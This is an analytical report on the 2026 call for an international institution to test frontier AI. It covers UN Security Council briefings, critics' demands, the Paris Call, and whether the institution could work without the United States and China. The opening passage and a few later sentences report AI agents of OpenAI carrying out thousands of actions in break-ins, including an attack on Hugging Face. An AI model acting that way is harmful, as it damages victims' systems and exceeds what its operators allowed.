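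Delangue's company, Hugging Face, was attacked in July. Its reconstruction of the attack lists about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, according to Stanciuc. A short incident summary would leave out most of what another company needs to recognise the same attack. Full records would be more useful, although OpenAI would have to remove passwords and victims' private data before sharing them.

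No request from a Chinese company is on record. Reuters had reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both publish the weights of capable models, were expected to brief the Council, and Zhang repeated this on the day of the meeting. But Xinhua, China's state news agency, named only the four speakers in the table, so the Council heard from three American companies and none from China, the other leading country in frontier AI.

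The meeting at least established the Council's interest in the subject. Liberia's ambassador argued that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He warned against waiting for a collapse before organising collective defences, and opposed both too much regulation and too little.

Altman told the ambassadors that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He may well mean it, but common rules would also protect OpenAI from competitors that save money by testing less. Both motives lead to the same request, so outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

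### Critics who think the Call too weak

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, answered the Call directly in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). The paper describes the proposed institution as one of several "excellent first steps". Another was an offer by Amodei and Altman to accept on-site inspectors who would test the safety of their systems. Brakel wants governments to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement (using AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same) until researchers have made it safe. He also wants more public money for hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China.

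The signatories can reply that they have little power over how an American company does its research, and that a limit nobody can check would favour whoever cheats. Verification therefore has to come before a limit, or at least at the same time. This is a good argument for paying for verification hardware now, which is also Brakel's second demand, but the Call provides no money for it.

Brakel also worries that governments might reward cooperative companies with a "liability shield", a law that protects them from lawsuits. Such protection has a precedent in the US, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that patients generally could not sue under state law over a medical device that federal regulators had approved after a full review. A year later it let a woman sue over a drug even though the same agency had approved its warning label. Congress had included a clause overriding state rules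 in the device law but not in the drug law. The institution's founders could avoid the problem by stating that passing a test does not excuse a developer from paying for harm.

His colleague Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, lists four things he thinks every country must do immediately:

- license AI systems both before development and before release
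- make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives
- halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement
- exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market

Governments could do most of this without an international institution. Germany or Australia could pass a liability law on its own, so the list is a fair criticism of governments that sign appeals and then do nothing at home. But a small country that excluded OpenAI would lose access to its models without making them any safer. Coordination would help, because a company can ignore Iceland more easily than it can ignore twenty countries and the EU.

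More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium, or temporary halt, on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Support extends beyond specialists in AI risk. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, announced in October 2026 that it had joined other members of IFEX, a network that defends free expression, in the call (*MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*).

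A moratorium would need almost everything the Call proposes. Governments would have to define which models it covered, check that nobody was training one, and meet to decide when to lift it. Supporters of a moratorium could therefore treat the institution as preparation for a halt. They reasonably fear that governments will instead use years of talks about an institution as a reason not to stop anything. The Call sets no deadline for the talks, though one would make such a delay harder.

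Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made a related criticism a week before the Call. In an open letter, he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", as Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports. The leaders' request for mandatory tests and independent evaluators only partly addresses his criticism, because they directed it at companies.

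### Critics who fear lost innovation and concentrated power

Trump and Helberg argue that restrictions would slow growth. The signatories' best answer is that the Call does not cover most AI. A hospital that uses software to read X-rays, or a start-up with a chatbot for farmers, has no frontier model to test. For the few companies affected, a few weeks of testing would be a small delay compared with the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on some of their own work after the summer's break-ins. The critics' argument is stronger over the long term, since regulators often extend a rule to new products and seldom remove one. The founders could reduce this risk by making standards expire unless members renew them.

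Large companies could also shape the rules to keep competitors out. If the required tests cost $5 million for each new model, that would be 0.025 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. The largest companies also employ many of the people who know how to design the tests. A threshold for revenue or training compute would exempt most small developers, as California's law does. It would also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model, so every developer should still have to report incidents.

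Many people who want strict rules still distrust the companies' motives. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody could really trust what "these self-interested billionaires say", but that governments should believe them about the danger. Bengio told the Security Council that he knew many people thought the warnings were a marketing stunt, but that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. The break-ins are also unlikely to have been advertising, because they embarrassed the companies and were reported by victims.

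A signatory warns more generally, in a comment on the *Pacing the Frontier* website, that although international coordination is necessary, "a bad implementation can make things worse". An institution that tested every frontier model would learn every developer's weaknesses, so anyone who controlled or hacked it would gain a great deal. Dividing the work among national institutes, so that no office held all the results, would limit the damage.

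Bengio named concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and loss of control as the three main threats from frontier AI. Delangue thinks the greatest danger is "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, between a few companies and everybody else, and between a few countries and the rest. His remedy is more open-source AI, which China also favours. This would spread power but make AI harder to control, since nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. The Call promises expertise and trusted evaluation for all regions, which is a safer way to spread some of the benefits, but the same few companies and countries would still control the models.

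### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It commits them to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

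The Paris text is weaker on testing than the September statement, in which the leaders asked for mandatory tests. A company that signed in Paris could decide that outside testing was not appropriate for a particular model. But several of the most important companies did sign in Paris, whereas the leaders in September only addressed companies. If the signatories do share their alerts, governments will get practical experience of incident reporting, and the institution could later take over a working system.

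The companies also signed, although their own government had not. The US government's refusal does not automatically stop American developers from cooperating with other countries, at least voluntarily.

António Guterres welcomed the leaders' plan by telephone before its launch, then made his own proposal in the General Assembly on 22 September. He asked countries to work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he called on them to develop the framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

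Governments could adopt a framework, meaning a set of agreed methods and duties, without founding a new body. Independent oversight is harder to arrange without one, so Guterres's proposal could lead to the institution indirectly. The deadline would fall in late November 2027. Before then, the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May, and Britain will have served most of its year as G20 chair. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to press for the proposal. His successor may have other priorities, and no Secretary-General can require member states to negotiate.

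The other developments that autumn each concerned only part of the proposal. In October about 400 scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing models that can hack, and in November Norway agreed to share testing expertise with Britain. France remains the only prominent addition to the September signatories. The Call proposes the institution in a single sentence, and so far no UN resolution has taken it up and no working group is designing it.

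### Whether it could work without the United States and China

The countries that signed at launch control a few important suppliers, but not the companies that train the most capable models.

| Part of the industry | Leading companies | Home | Signed at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States | No |
| Leading open-weight models | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba | China | No |
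| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | No |
| Advanced chip manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan | Not a UN member |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea | No |
| Machines for the finest chip patterns | ASML | Netherlands | Yes |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss | Germany | Yes |

The Scientific Panel estimates that the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. If neither country joined the institution, its members would have at most the remaining 10 percent, and probably less, because Japan, Britain and others have not joined the Call either.

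If the United States and China did not join, the institution's work on standards would be affected least, because it could write them without American or Chinese members and the EU could apply them to models sold in Europe. Applying them to models that developers used only internally would be much harder.

Verification would be less complete. Evaluators could download Chinese models whose developers publish the weights, and could test American ones if the companies agreed. Signatories could also make inspections a condition of operating data centres on their territory. In 2025 OpenAI announced data-centre projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the Call. A company that disliked the condition could train its models in Texas and use the foreign site only to serve customers. The US government, which controls exports of advanced chips to the Emirates, might also object.

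The institution's ability to convene the signatories would suffer most, because it might not know there was anything to discuss. Suppose an American laboratory finds in March 2027 that an internal model can break into most hospital networks. If the company told the signatories, they could meet the next day. If it told only its own government, the others might not find out until the first hospital was attacked. A voluntary promise like the one in Paris would help only until a company or its government decided that a particular secret was too valuable to share.

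Bringing in China would add the second-largest group of developers, but it would also make American companies and the US government less willing to show the institution unreleased models, so it would not solve this on its own.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a useful precedent for going ahead without some major powers. Canada and Norway led the negotiations outside the UN and finished in about a year. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but more than 160 other countries did, and those countries destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also influenced the United States, which announced in 2014 that it would stop using these mines outside Korea, though Trump reversed this in 2020.

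After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided they needed mines as long as their neighbour had them, and in 2025 they announced that they were leaving the mine treaty. Finland, Estonia and Latvia also signed the Call. Finland started it with Norway, which stayed in the treaty. An AI institution without the two leading powers could have the same problem. It might do useful work for years, but a member that developed its own frontier model would have a strong reason to leave if its rivals did not accept the same limits.
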